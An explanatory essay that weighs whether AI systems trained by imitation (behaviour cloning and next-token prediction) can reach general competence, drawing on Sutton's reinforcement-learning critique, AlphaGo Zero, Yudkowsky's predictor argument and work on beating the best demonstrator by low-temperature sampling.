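# Whether imitation of human behaviour in narrow skills can extend to general competence

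## What it means to learn by imitation

Imitation learning trains a machine to act by giving it records of how someone else acted. Each record pairs a situation with what a person did in it, and training adjusts the machine until its choices resemble the recorded ones. Researchers have applied the method to driving since the 1980s, and much of the training behind today's chatbots has the same form. The records cover particular skills, mostly in ordinary circumstances. Researchers disagree about whether a system that learns from them can become competent in general, at open-ended tasks and in situations nobody recorded.

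### Copying a driver

A policy is a rule that maps a situation to an action, or to probabilities over several possible actions. In current systems the rule is a neural network. Nobody understands the inner workings of these networks well, so people judge them by their outputs, and a network judged that way is called a black-box policy. The demonstrator is whoever supplies the behaviour to copy, and a demonstration is a record of the demonstrator's situations and actions. Papers usually call the demonstrator the "expert", but the demonstrator may not be skilled. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, define the expert as an arbitrary policy and do not assume that it acts well. The demonstrator also doesn't have to be a person. In *LM-GRASP* (2026), a language model copies a search program that puts jobs in order.

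The simplest kind of imitation learning is behaviour cloning: predict the demonstrator's next action from the situation, using recorded examples only. The usual measure of error is the log loss,

loss = sum over all recorded examples of −log p(action taken | situation),

where p is the probability that the policy gave to the action the demonstrator actually took. A probability near 1 costs almost nothing and a probability near 0 costs a great deal. Training changes the numbers inside the network so as to make the sum small.

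Suppose the records contain ten scenes that give the policy the same input, each with a traffic light turning amber at the same distance. The driver brakes in nine of them and drives on in one. If the policy gives braking the probability p, its loss over the ten scenes is −9 log p − log(1 − p). Using natural logarithms, the loss is 6.93 at p = 0.5, 4.70 at p = 0.99, and a minimum of 3.25 at p = 0.9. At p = 1 the loss is infinite, because the policy gives zero probability to driving on, which the driver did once.

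Cloning therefore reproduces how often the driver took each action. If the tenth scene was a lapse of attention, the policy learns to repeat it at the same rate, because the formula doesn't measure whether braking was wise. Foster and colleagues also describe a cruder version that only counts mismatches. On these ten scenes, a policy that always brakes would score best under that rule, with one mismatch, and would not repeat the lapse. An engineer can get the same effect after log-loss training by always taking the most probable action. This makes the car steadier than the driver it learned from, so even in this toy case a copy need not share every fault of the original.

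### Predicting text as a form of copying

Few researchers describe their work as imitation, which the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thought misleading. In *How common is imitation?*, Christiano (2016) argued that imitation was a dominant way of training AI systems. Object recognition systems copied the people who had labelled the pictures, translation systems copied translators, and transcription systems copied transcribers. The main exceptions were reinforcement learning and game-playing programs, though a recent Go result had also come from copying experts. He guessed that imitation techniques might stop working at some point, and that developers would then replace or augment them.

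Braking changes the scene a driver sees next, whereas labelling a photograph has no effect on the next photograph. Writing is like driving in this way, because each word becomes part of the context in which the writer chooses the next one.

Next-token prediction trains a language model to guess each token, which is a word or piece of a word, from the tokens before it. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) gives the objective as the average, over a text, of −log π(xᵢ | x₍<ᵢ₎), where xᵢ is the i-th token, x₍<ᵢ₎ is everything before it and π is the policy. This is the driver's formula divided by the length of the text. The situation is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the demonstrator is whoever wrote the passage. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) gives the example of a model with a vocabulary of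 32,000 tokens. Given "The quick brown fox", training raises the probability of "jumps" relative to all the other tokens. Once "jumps" is added to the text, training raises the probability of "over". Foster and colleagues likewise treat log-loss cloning as the basis of language modelling.

The match is exact for the training objective, but we can infer less from it about what the network does inside. In Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, the blogger Scott Alexander argues that prediction shaped the network much as evolution shaped people, who do not think about reproduction while doing arithmetic. A network that must predict what follows "three plus three is" may end up with a mechanism for adding. His evidence is a study of how Anthropic's model Claude predicts line breaks, which found that the network tracks its position in the line with helical structures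 in a six-dimensional space, not with a table of which word tends to follow which. One such case doesn't show that prediction always produces a general mechanism, but it does show that we can't conclude a network merely copies just because it was trained to copy.

### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning, the system tries actions, something scores the outcomes, and training makes the actions behind high scores more likely. A car in a simulator might earn a point for every journey without a collision, and it could learn a way of braking that no driver ever showed it. Imitation involves no such score, but people often choose it for two reasons that Foster and colleagues set out. Showing a robot how to grasp an object can be much easier than writing down a reward that produces good grasping, and a learner that copies doesn't have to find the right action by trial and error.

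### How a leading model of 2026 is built

Today's leading language models have had both kinds of training. They first learn to predict the next token in a huge body of material. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports training on 45 trillion tokens of mixed text and images, and Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text for Claude Opus 5. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text but has not been specifically trained to follow instructions.

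Supervised fine-tuning usually comes next. It is also imitation, with the same loss, but on examples that the developers have chosen or produced for the purpose. *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026) describes it for a model that operates software through the screen. Each training example is one step of a recorded task. The model receives the instruction, the recent history and the current screen, and learns to reproduce the target response, which contains some written reasoning and the action to execute. Xiaomi did this to have a stable policy ready before reinforcement learning began. The order matters because a model that never succeeds earns a reward of zero on every attempt, which leaves reinforcement learning nothing to strengthen. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), an engineer's handbook, advises getting as far as possible with fine-tuning first.

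Developers then use reinforcement learning, which trains the model to produce outputs that score well. The score may come from a program, such as a unit test on code or an exact-match check on an answer, or from another model trained on people's preferences. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) credits reinforcement learning with the ability of the company's models to reason at length before they answer.

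DeepSeek calls fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning the standard paradigm. It adds a further step, on-policy distillation, in which the model makes its own attempts and is trained to bring its probabilities closer to those of a teacher model. In this step the model imitates a machine, in situations that its own attempts led to. Other developers use a different order. In the family that *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes, three models were fine-tuned after reinforcement learning, and two others had no reinforcement learning.

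A leading model is therefore poor evidence about imitation alone. It may succeed at something new mainly because of reward. If it fails, the cause may be a limited set of fine-tuning examples or a badly chosen reward, and another imitator might do better. The effects of the training stages are also hard to separate. The K2-Horizon developers drew their fine-tuning examples mainly from two other companies' models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to build its V4 models, so a model trained on their output indirectly imitates skills that reward helped to produce. Even the first stage no longer relies only on human data. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists synthetic data from other models among the training material.

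Cleaner evidence comes from base models, from robots and cars trained only by behavioural cloning, and from comparisons of the same model before and after reinforcement learning. Researchers disagree about how much reinforcement learning improves performance.

### Having a skill and acquiring one

General competence is the ability to do, or learn to do, a wide and open-ended range of tasks, including tasks absent from training. By including both doing and learning, this definition covers both sides of an old disagreement about AI. In 1968, Marvin Minsky defined AI as making machines perform tasks that would require intelligence in a human. John McCarthy, another founder of the field, leaned towards machines that do tasks they have never seen and that nobody has prepared them for.

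Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, firmly supports the second idea and makes it more precise by defining intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it started with and how much experience it had. He argues that skill alone is misleading because developers can produce as much of it as they like with unlimited data or enough built-in knowledge. In his example, nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have learned it with some general ability that would also be useful elsewhere. We can't conclude the same about a chess program, since the general ability may have belonged to its programmers.

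Behaviour cloning seems to be the clearest case of a model gaining a skill without learning how to acquire one, because the demonstrator has already done the learning and the data record only the result. I think this is less true of text, since a good deal of human writing shows people working through problems that were new to them. A model that predicts such passages well may learn some of how to work through new problems.

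Chollet himself allows that skill is the right measure when handling a task exactly as specified is all anyone wants from the system.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that Chollet's definition is tied to one class of abstract puzzle, so it may end up measuring aptitude for those puzzles. His test, ARC, began as a set of such puzzles, and its third version consists of small turn-based games without instructions, in which the player has to discover the rules and the goal. In September 2026 ARC Prize reported, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, that Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only its own notes, and 99.9% with software that also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves. With that software and at its highest reasoning setting, it needed fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of levels. This is strong evidence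 that a machine can learn efficiently within games whose mechanics are fixed and closed-ended, though ARC Prize does not call it general intelligence. It is not evidence for imitation in particular, because OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model to advances in reinforcement learning as well as in pre-training.

### Typical situations and rare ones

The training distribution is the range of situations that the training examples come from, along with how often each occurs. Average-case performance is success averaged over situations, weighted by how often each usually occurs. An edge case is a rare situation that typical data barely cover or leave out.

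The log loss is a sum over examples, so common situations dominate it. If ten of a million recorded driving scenes show a child running into the road, and a policy gives the driver's emergency stop a probability of only 0.01 in each of the ten, those scenes add about 46 to the loss. Reducing the loss by 0.0001 in every other scene would lower the total by about 100. A network that cannot do both therefore reduces its loss more by making the imperceptible improvement in ordinary driving. If it handles all ten emergencies wrongly and everything else correctly, its accuracy is still 99.999%.

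A model's average performance is therefore not a reliable guide to its worst-case performance, or vice versa. OpenAI built some of the safety tests in Astra's system card around conversations that earlier models had handled badly, and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. A model can score poorly on these tests and still behave well in everyday use.

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a system meets in use and those in its training distribution. It can come from a new object or new hardware. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that recognises a new cup but doesn't know how to grip it, or that has learned a motion its new arm cannot make. The policy can also cause the shift itself, when a small mistake leads to a situation the demonstrator never showed and further mistakes follow, a process called compounding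 error. Developers can respond by changing the data. Xiaomi's fine-tuning set deliberately mixes common tasks with rare requests and examples of recovery from errors. This helps with the rare cases that someone has thought of or already run into, and much of the argument is about how far it helps with the rest.

Researchers hold four main views on whether imitation can lead to general competence. Some think copying people is the wrong starting point, because intelligence consists in learning from the consequences of one's own actions. Others think a system that learns to predict people need not be limited to human ability, because predicting everything people write could require more ability than any of the writers had. A third group takes a middle position, that imitation supplies knowledge and a workable first policy, and practice with reward develops the remaining competence. A fourth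 group doubts the reliability of imitation, because success in typical cases is weak evidence of success in the rare cases on which general competence depends.

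## The view that copying people is the wrong starting point

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Turing Award for founding modern reinforcement learning, thinks that building a machine to imitate people is the wrong starting point, and that more data will not fix the problem. He made the case in *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Patel argued the other side throughout, so the interview shows fairly precisely where they disagree.

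### Predicting people and predicting the world

Sutton defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, and says a machine learns from experience when it acts, observes what happens and adjusts. A language model instead learns from records of what people did in given situations. Sutton concludes that it can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. In his view, it only mimics people, who have a model of the world, and has no such model itself.

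Patel objected that nobody could predict trillions of tokens of text without some model of the world, and that next-token prediction already involves guessing what comes next and correcting the guess. Sutton replied that the next token is the model's own action, which is different from the world's response to that action.

This is a fair description of a chatbot answering a user, but it fits a base model in training less well. The training text includes both sides of conversations, programs followed by their output, and laboratory reports that end with what the experiment produced. The model has to predict all of it, including the replies, outputs and results. But at this stage it never chooses an action of its own and observes the result. If every driver in the records slows down before a certain bend, a model of those records may learn that slow cars stay on the road, but it will have little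 evidence about what happens at twice the speed. A learner that can act could find out by trying higher speeds, though it would crash some cars.

Sutton also objects that a language model's weights stay fixed once people are using it, which is a separate problem from how the model first learned.

### No goal, no right answer

Sutton rejects the usual defence of imitation, which is that it gives a system a good prior, meaning starting beliefs that later experience can correct. He told Patel that a prior has to be a belief about something, and that a pure imitator has nothing to be right or wrong about. In reinforcement learning the right action is the one that earns reward, so the reward can be used to check whether an action was right. The log loss provides no such check, as the example of the amber light showed.

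He would start from a continuing stream of sensations, actions and rewards. Everything the agent knows is then a claim about that stream, such as what will follow if it takes a certain action, and the agent can test the claim by seeing what happens. His standard design has four parts: a policy, a perception component that works out what situation the agent is in, a model of what each action leads to, and a value function that predicts future reward.

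The value function lets the agent learn from a reward that is still far off. Sutton's method for training it, temporal difference learning, compares successive predictions:

error = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here V(s) is the reward the agent predicts from situation s onwards, r is the reward it receives on this step, s′ is the situation it reaches, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. Suppose a chess program earns 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, with γ set to 1. It estimates its chance of winning at 0.5, captures a piece, and raises the estimate to 0.7. No reward has arrived, but the error is +0.2, so the program becomes more likely to choose the move that led to the capture and raises its estimate for the earlier position. Sutton thinks the same mechanism explains how someone can spend ten years building a company and know along the way that things are going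 well.

The claim that imitation supplies no prior seems too strong. A cloned driving policy has no goal of its own, but once an engineer adds a reward for arriving safely, the 90% probability it assigns to braking becomes a guess that experience can confirm or correct. That guess is far better than a random network's. Patel sees imitation and reinforcement learning as continuous for this kind of reason. Sutton allowed in the interview that starting from human knowledge need not be bad. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 podcast episode from the venture capital firm Sequoia, he said that prior knowledge and new learning should work together. He still objects that in practice, over the history of AI, they have worked against each other.

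### The bitter lesson

Sutton described that history in a 2019 essay, *The Bitter Lesson*. Researchers kept building their own understanding of a subject into their programs. This helped for a while, but general methods that improve with more computation, mainly search and learning, eventually did better. Chess programs that searched huge numbers of positions beat programs designed around how masters think. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on hand-written knowledge of words and the vocal tract.

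Many people in the industry cite the essay as a reason to build larger language models. Sutton considers these models both a positive and a negative example. They turned huge amounts of computation into ability, as he explained to Sequoia, but they did it by absorbing human knowledge, and the internet is finite. He expects systems that gather their own data to overtake them. When Patel asked why developers couldn't begin with a language model and add experience later, Sutton answered that people who begin with human knowledge get locked into it. He admitted that his psychological explanation for this was speculation.

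The history in the essay only partly supports this forecast. The losing programs contained knowledge that researchers had written in by hand, but the winners in speech and vision learned by imitation, in Christiano's broad sense of the word. The record is therefore good evidence that learning works better than hand-coding, but much weaker evidence that learning from experience works better than imitation. Board games provide a direct comparison of those two.

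### Beyond the demonstrator

Sutton and his former student David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on game-playing programs, put forward a more moderate version of the view in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They grant that imitation reproduces many human abilities to a competent level and gave language models a breadth that earlier reinforcement learning never had. But they doubt that imitation alone can reach superhuman ability in many important areas. They argue that the best human data are running out, and that the data cannot include theorems nobody has proved. They imagine a system trained on the thought of 5,000 years ago, which might explain a physical problem in terms of spirits in things. People got past such ideas by testing them against the world, which a system that only copies its sources cannot do.

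Their best evidence comes from Go. MIT Technology Review's *How AlphaZero has rewritten the rules of game play on its own* (2019) recounts that DeepMind's first AlphaGo learned the game by studying human play. AlphaGo then improved through reinforcement learning, playing games against itself. With this combination of imitation and practice, it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, in 2016.

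Silver and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*, removed the human games. AlphaGo Zero began with the rules and a network of random weights. For any position the network gives a probability p for each move and an estimate v of who will win. Before each move the program runs 1,600 simulated continuations, using p to choose which moves to explore and v to judge where they lead. This search yields a new set of move probabilities, π, which is usually better than the network's first guess. The program plays both sides to the end and records the result z, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training then reduces

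loss = (z − v)² − sum over moves of π log p,

plus a small penalty on large weights. The improved network guides the next round of search, and the cycle repeats.

After three days and 4.9 million games of training, AlphaGo Zero beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee by 100 games to 0, using 4 of Google's specialised chips against its opponent's 48. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design purely to imitate human players, using records of their games. It predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero's network but played worse, and the self-taught program overtook it within the first 24 hours of training. This comparison is more informative about imitation than the 100 wins because the two systems differed mainly in what they learned from, and it shows that closer resemblance to skilled people does not guarantee greater skill.

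The 100–0 score is harder to interpret because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network and a simpler search than the program it beat. On the Elo scale, which measures playing strength, the version that beat Lee stood at 3,739, and AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185 after a longer run of 40 days. Huang and Lin, in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, credit a jump of about this size to the removal of human training. However, DeepMind's intermediate program, AlphaGo Master, used the new network design and learning method but started from human games, and it reached 4,858. More than three quarters of the gain therefore came in a program that began by imitating people. AlphaGo Zero still beat Master by 89 games to 11, so the human start was at best no help in the end and possibly a handicap, but it did not prevent most of the improvement.

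The formula adds another complication, because its second term is the log loss used in behaviour cloning, with the search in place of the human driver. AlphaGo Zero therefore also learns its moves by copying a demonstrator. But its demonstrator is always somewhat stronger than the network and improves whenever the network does, whereas a collection of recorded human games does not improve.

### What Go has and most of life lacks

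That cycle depends on two features of Go. The rules are a perfect simulator, so the program can compute exactly what position each move will produce, and every finished game has a clear winner. AlphaGo Zero also played 4.9 million games in three days, which would take a person playing ten games a day more than 1,300 years. Surgery, teaching and management have no such simulator, and often no agreed way to score the results.

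Silver and Sutton acknowledge that the game-playing systems did not progress from closed problems with one exact reward to open-ended problems with many vague ones. They sketch a way to take rewards from things that are already measured. A fitness assistant might learn from the user's heart rate and sleep, and a language tutor from exam results, while a second network could weigh these signals according to what the user wants. The obvious worry is that a tutor rewarded for exam results will teach to the exam. People's goals also include many things that no wearable device records.

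Their own example of the new approach also begins with human data. AlphaProof, DeepMind's program for formal mathematics, was first trained on about a hundred thousand human-written proofs, then generated a hundred million more through reinforcement learning. It reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Mathematics shares Go's advantages because the rules are known and a proof checker can determine definitively whether a proof is correct. Sutton says in both interviews that in games and proofs the machine already has the model it plans with, but it has to learn how the physical and social world works.

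Pure reinforcement learners haven't shown much generality either. MuZero, a successor of AlphaGo Zero, learned games without being given the rules, but Patel, citing the philosopher Toby Ord, noted that DeepMind had to train a separate copy for each game. Sutton replied, correctly, that nobody had set out to build one agent for all of them, but he added that no current method is good at carrying learning over from one situation to another. There is therefore less evidence that learning from experience alone leads to general competence than that it leads to peak performance.

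### Infants, squirrels and seal hunters

Sutton's remaining argument is about how children and animals learn. When Patel suggested that children begin by imitating, Sutton disagreed. Infants wave their hands and move their eyes, he said, and nobody tells them which movements are correct. He added that psychologists know of basic processes for prediction and for trial and error, but none for imitation. He considered school a late and unusual exception, and pointed out that squirrels learn without it.

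A learner copies a result but has to discover the actions that produce it. Sutton's example, given to Sequoia, was that someone can tell him that the capital of France is Paris, but no one tells him how to move his muscles to say it. Khurram Javed, his former student, added that if he moved his own tongue and vocal cords exactly as Sutton does, he would make a different sound.

Some research on newborns supports Sutton. Oostenbroek and colleagues (2016), in *Comprehensive longitudinal study challenges the existence of neonatal imitation in humans*, followed 106 infants over their first nine weeks and found no sign that they copied gestures such as sticking out the tongue, although earlier psychologists had reported such copying. By the age of three or four, however, children copy even actions that serve no purpose. Horner and Whiten (2005), in *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching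 in chimpanzees and children*, showed chimpanzees and children a person opening a puzzle box with a mixture of useful and useless actions. When the box was transparent, so that anyone could see which steps did nothing, the chimpanzees dropped those steps but the children still copied them.

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich has an explanation for why this apparently foolish habit is useful. As Patel summarised it to Sutton, no individual could work out alone how to hunt a seal in the Arctic, from making the equipment to preparing the meat safely. Groups developed the method over generations, and each newcomer has to imitate the elders before adjusting it. An example in Henrich's *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) bears even more directly on Sutton's argument. Some varieties of cassava contain cyanide. Boiling removes the bitter taste and prevents immediate sickness, but it can leave enough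 poison to do harm over years. Amazonian peoples scrape, grate, wash and rest the root for days before they eat it. A cook who learned only from consequences would see no benefit from the extra steps, drop them, and slowly poison the family.

Sutton told Patel that he agreed with all this but still thought it a small addition to trial and error. He believes that anyone who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding a person. That may be right, but nobody has built an AI with a squirrel's abilities. People also want general AI to do things that humans can do and squirrels can't, such as designing chips or treating disease, and those abilities depend on a great deal of copying.

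The point about muscles also applies less to text than to robots. A robot arm differs from a human arm, so the demonstrator's movements may be wrong for it. At the level where a language model works, a writer's actions are the words on the page, and the model can produce exactly the same words. But the record often leaves out the thinking that led to them, which is probably the better form of Sutton's complaint.

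### Two companies without much to show yet

In July 2026 Sutton and Javed left the startup Keen Technologies to found Oak Lab. Constantin (2026), in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, quotes Sutton as calling current deep learning "weak and inefficient" and in need of a thorough reworking. According to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*, he had argued the month before that generative AI imitates well but cannot evaluate what it produces, and so cannot make real discoveries. This is a reasonable criticism of imitation alone, but it has less force when developers add a separate system to evaluate the output, as DeepMind did with AlphaProof's proof checker.

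Sutton outlined the design in a 2025 conference talk, *The Oak Architecture*. Every part of the agent keeps learning, each weight has its own learning rate, which the agent also learns, and the agent keeps inventing new abstractions to plan with. The long-term target is an agent with a trillion parameters that runs on 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses. Javed told Sequoia that storing that many parameters in today's memory would alone take more than 20 watts, and that he was thinking five to ten years ahead. His example of a task with no one to copy was a drone that finds its way by echolocation, like a bat. He and Sutton reported no results, and Javed warned that performance on the new path would almost certainly get worse before it got better, so a few poor years would not count against the idea.

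Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, has far more money. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) reports that it raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion. *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that it chose Google Cloud in June to supply its computing. Huang and Lin, who invested in it for Sequoia, describe the plan as an agent that, without pre-training or imitation, learns everything from its own actions "in a world built to teach it". The plan still needs a simulator, because someone has to build that world. The company confirmed its new hires to Kahn in September but declined to say more, and its public record so far consists of funding, staff and computing power.

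Three of those hires worked with Silver on AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II. Like Go, the game has a simulator and a clear winner, but a match takes thousands of actions and random play almost never produces a sensible plan. AlphaStar started by imitating human replays. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals et al., 2019) reported that imitation alone put it above 84% of ranked players, that reinforcement learning took it above 99.8%, and that versions without the human data were much weaker. Ineffable is now attempting a much larger problem than StarCraft without human data.

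## The view that predicting people has no human ceiling

Silver and Sutton doubt that human data can teach a system much that people don't already know. Others think they overlook the difference between writing a text and predicting it. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the dangers of AI, argued that predicting a person's next word can take more intelligence than the person needed to write it. He was answering people who expected language models such as OpenAI's GPTs to stop at the level of the humans whose text they learn from.

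### Why predicting can be harder than writing

Yudkowsky suggests that the internet probably contains a list in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the two primes. Suppose one line reads "8,633, 89, 97". A model predicting this line from left to right gets 8,633 first and has to work out the 89. Only 24 primes are small enough to be the smaller factor. A model that guesses evenly among them has a log loss of log 24, about 3.2, while a model that can factor has a loss close to zero. Training therefore favours factoring, even though whoever wrote the list only multiplied.

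Yudkowsky doesn't expect a GPT to manage this with large primes. But much ordinary text is also harder to predict than to write. A scientist writing a results section records what the experiment produced, while a model predicting that section has to work out the results in advance. A songwriter may spend an hour on a verse that the model has to predict word by word, with a fixed amount of computation for each word.

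Predicting a human mistake can also take more knowledge than making it. Someone can misspell a word without knowing why, but a model needs information about both the word and the writer to give that particular misspelling a high probability. Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress who plays an error-prone character without being error-prone herself.

### What a hard objective leaves open

The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit agreed, in the comments on Yudkowsky's post, that the task has no human ceiling, but said that this tells us little about what a model will learn. Some people try to predict winning lottery numbers, he pointed out, and that doesn't show they have any ability to do so. A network has limited capacity, and common text dominates the loss, so a model's loss rises very little if it never learns the factoring needed to predict rare lists of primes. Kulveit thought that random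 human mistakes aren't worth the effort of predicting, and that the easiest way to predict someone's systematic mistakes would often be to reproduce the thinking that led to them. A model that did this would be closer to an imitator than to Yudkowsky's actress.

Paul Christiano made a similar point with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which each player sees an encrypted copy of the opponent's move before playing. Perfect play would require breaking the encryption, but a policy that wins a third of its games has done nothing impressive, however hard the game is to play perfectly.

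These replies are right about Yudkowsky's more dramatic statements. He called it a "naked mathematical truth" that a GPT's training task is harder than being a human. Kulveit answered that human brains also try to predict their sensory input, and that this task has no upper limit either, since it includes predicting the output of a particle collider. In a comment under *GPTs are predictors not imitators* on LessWrong, Yudkowsky explained that he had meant only to reject the argument that copying human text can't produce abilities that humans lack, not to compare the two tasks in principle.

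That narrower claim still holds, because better predictions lower the log loss even after a model reaches human level. Any ceiling therefore has to come from the amount of data, the size and design of the network, or the length of training. One sceptic on LessWrong saw no reason to think that real networks would ever get good enough at prediction for this to matter, and the argument about the objective alone doesn't show that they will.

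Christiano also asked whether a model thinks well in order to predict what people write or because it copies the steps they write down, a question the loss function does not settle. He proposed asking a model to predict how a news story will turn out, then asking it to predict what a person would write while reasoning step by step about the outcome. If the second request produces better answers, some of the model's ability comes from copying useful human steps. Christiano expected copying to be more useful for most economically valuable work, but agreed that it would eventually be mostly unnecessary for a good enough predictor.

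The commenters also argued about chess. One, writing as titotal, imagined a future GPT trained on every human game and no computer games. It would play as people do, and Stockfish, a chess engine designed to win, would crush it. Tom Shlomi replied that texts often give the outcome before the events that led to it. If the training records name the winner before the moves, a user can start a new record with "White wins" and the model will predict a winner's moves. A similar method has worked elsewhere. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) cites Decision Transformer, an earlier system that learned to predict sequences of actions labelled with their scores. When users asked for a high score, it could do better than the best sequence in its training data. Titotal wasn't convinced, because the model would still be matching patterns in human wins. That does seem to limit how far the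 method can go in chess, since human games contain little evidence about what beats Stockfish.

### Predicting results before they are known

Machines passed people at the narrow task of next-token prediction some time ago. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022) describes two direct comparisons on ordinary web text, in which people did consistently worse than even small models of the time. The training task itself therefore does not limit a model to human performance. However, *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) points out that the models may have done better because they stored more general knowledge, and that a system can predict the next token very well and still plan badly.

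Yudkowsky's example of the results section allows a more interesting test. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) asked neuroscientists to tell real abstracts from a neuroscience journal apart from copies rewritten to have a substantially different result. Models were tested on the same pairs, and the version a model predicted better, with the lower average log loss per token, counted as its choice. Guessing would score 50%. The 171 neuroscientists averaged 63.4%, rising to 66.2% among those who rated themselves most expert on the item. The 15 models averaged 81.4%.

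Versions tuned for conversation did worse than their base models, so this ability came from next-token prediction rather than later training. Luo and colleagues found no sign that the models had memorised the abstracts. The models did much worse when they saw only the sentences that differed, so they were also using the background and methods. The correlation in item difficulty was 0.75 between one model and another, but only 0.15 between models and neuroscientists. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that models trained on scientific text in reverse order also excel at the test, which suggests that they don't need to process text the way a human reader does.

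Part of the advantage may come from the wording, though. Scientists write the opening of an abstract after they know the result, and may hint at it without meaning to. A model that has read millions of abstracts could pick up such hints without knowing more about the brain than a neuroscientist does.

Models did less well in later tests. *SciPredict* (2026) reports that they predicted the outcomes of experiments across the natural sciences with 14–26% accuracy, compared with about 20% for human experts. The experts could tell which experiments they were able to predict, as their accuracy rose from about 5% on those they considered unpredictable to about 80% on those they considered predictable, while the models stayed at about 20% however confident they were. Leading models have usually had reinforcement learning too, so this doesn't measure imitation alone. *Predicting Empirical AI Research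 Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) reports that, without special preparation, OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance at predicting which of two AI research ideas would work better. The paper attributes this to poor elicitation, meaning that the models may have an ability that a plain question doesn't bring out. The neuroscience test avoided that problem by reading the models' probabilities directly.

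### Four meanings of "superhuman"

Whether imitators can beat people depends partly on which people they are compared with. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, distinguishes four standards for this comparison. Suppose Ann and Ben each answer two questions, and the true answer to both is 10. Ann says 10 and 14, and Ben says 16 and 10. Ann's mean squared error is 8 and Ben's is 18.

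| Standard | The machine has to match or beat | Error in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | the average of the people's errors | 13 |
| Medium | the error of their averaged answers (13 and 12) | 6.5 |
| Strong | the error of the best person overall (Ann) | 8 |
| Super-strong | the error of whoever is best on each question | 0 |

In this example the averaged answers are better than Ann's, but with other numbers they could be worse, so neither the medium nor the strong standard is always harder to beat. To beat the super-strong standard, a machine must answer a question better than any person did. Most reports of "superhuman" performance are about beating a lower standard than this.

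Cunningham then builds a simple mathematical model of people who learn from the world, write down answers, and train a machine on what they wrote. If there is one person who records every observation, and the machine generalises in the same way as that person, it becomes an exact copy, including what the person doesn't know. If the person records only some of the observations, the machine will usually be worse. An imitator therefore needs some other advantage to outperform people, and Cunningham describes five possible sources: noise in the human answers, specialisation among the people, interpolation between what different people know, better priors, and tacit knowledge. He thinks that removing noise and combining specialists can easily meet the first three standards, but that the super-strong standard requires interpolation, priors or tacit knowledge.

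### Removing mistakes

People answer the same question differently, and the same person may answer it differently on different days. If they err in different directions, a machine that gives the typical answer will avoid most of their errors.

Zhang and colleagues worked out when this is enough to beat the best demonstrator, which they call transcendence. They assume unlimited data and a model that learns the demonstrators' behaviour perfectly. They also assume that, in every situation, each of the *k* demonstrators is equally likely to have supplied the example. If the model then draws its actions at random with the probabilities it has learned,

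score of the copy = (score of demonstrator 1 + … + score of demonstrator k) / k.

An average can't be higher than its highest member, so plain imitation never beats the best demonstrator under these assumptions.

The result changes if the model doesn't choose actions with the probabilities it learned. Temperature, written τ, controls how strongly a model favours its most probable actions. The usual method is to raise each probability to the power 1/τ and rescale so that the total is 1. At τ = 1 the probabilities stay as the model learned them, and when τ is close to zero the model nearly always takes the most probable action. Zhang and colleagues proved that a model outperforms the best demonstrator at sufficiently low temperatures if and only if it would do so by always taking the most probable action.

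Suppose that every player in a collection of chess games finds the right move in some position 40% of the time, and that the other 60% of choices are split evenly among six wrong moves. A model sampling at temperature τ = 1 is also right 40% of the time. This rises to 73% at τ = 0.5 and 98% at τ = 0.25. A model that always plays the most common move is right every time, so it outperforms every player in the data in that position.

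But suppose the wrong 60% of moves are all the same tempting mistake. That mistake is then the most common move, so lowering the temperature takes the model from 40% right to 0%, worse than any of the players. The method works like a vote, so it makes a widely shared error more frequent.

A vote can also succeed when very few of the voters know the answer. Zhang and colleagues consider demonstrators who are perfect in their own area and guess evenly elsewhere. With ten possible answers and 100 demonstrators, only one of whom knows the subject, the right answer gets 10.9% of the choices and each wrong answer gets 9.9%. A model trained on enough of this data and sampled at a low temperature will pick the right answer. But the margin is only one percentage point, so a slight shared preference for one wrong answer would be enough to reverse the result.

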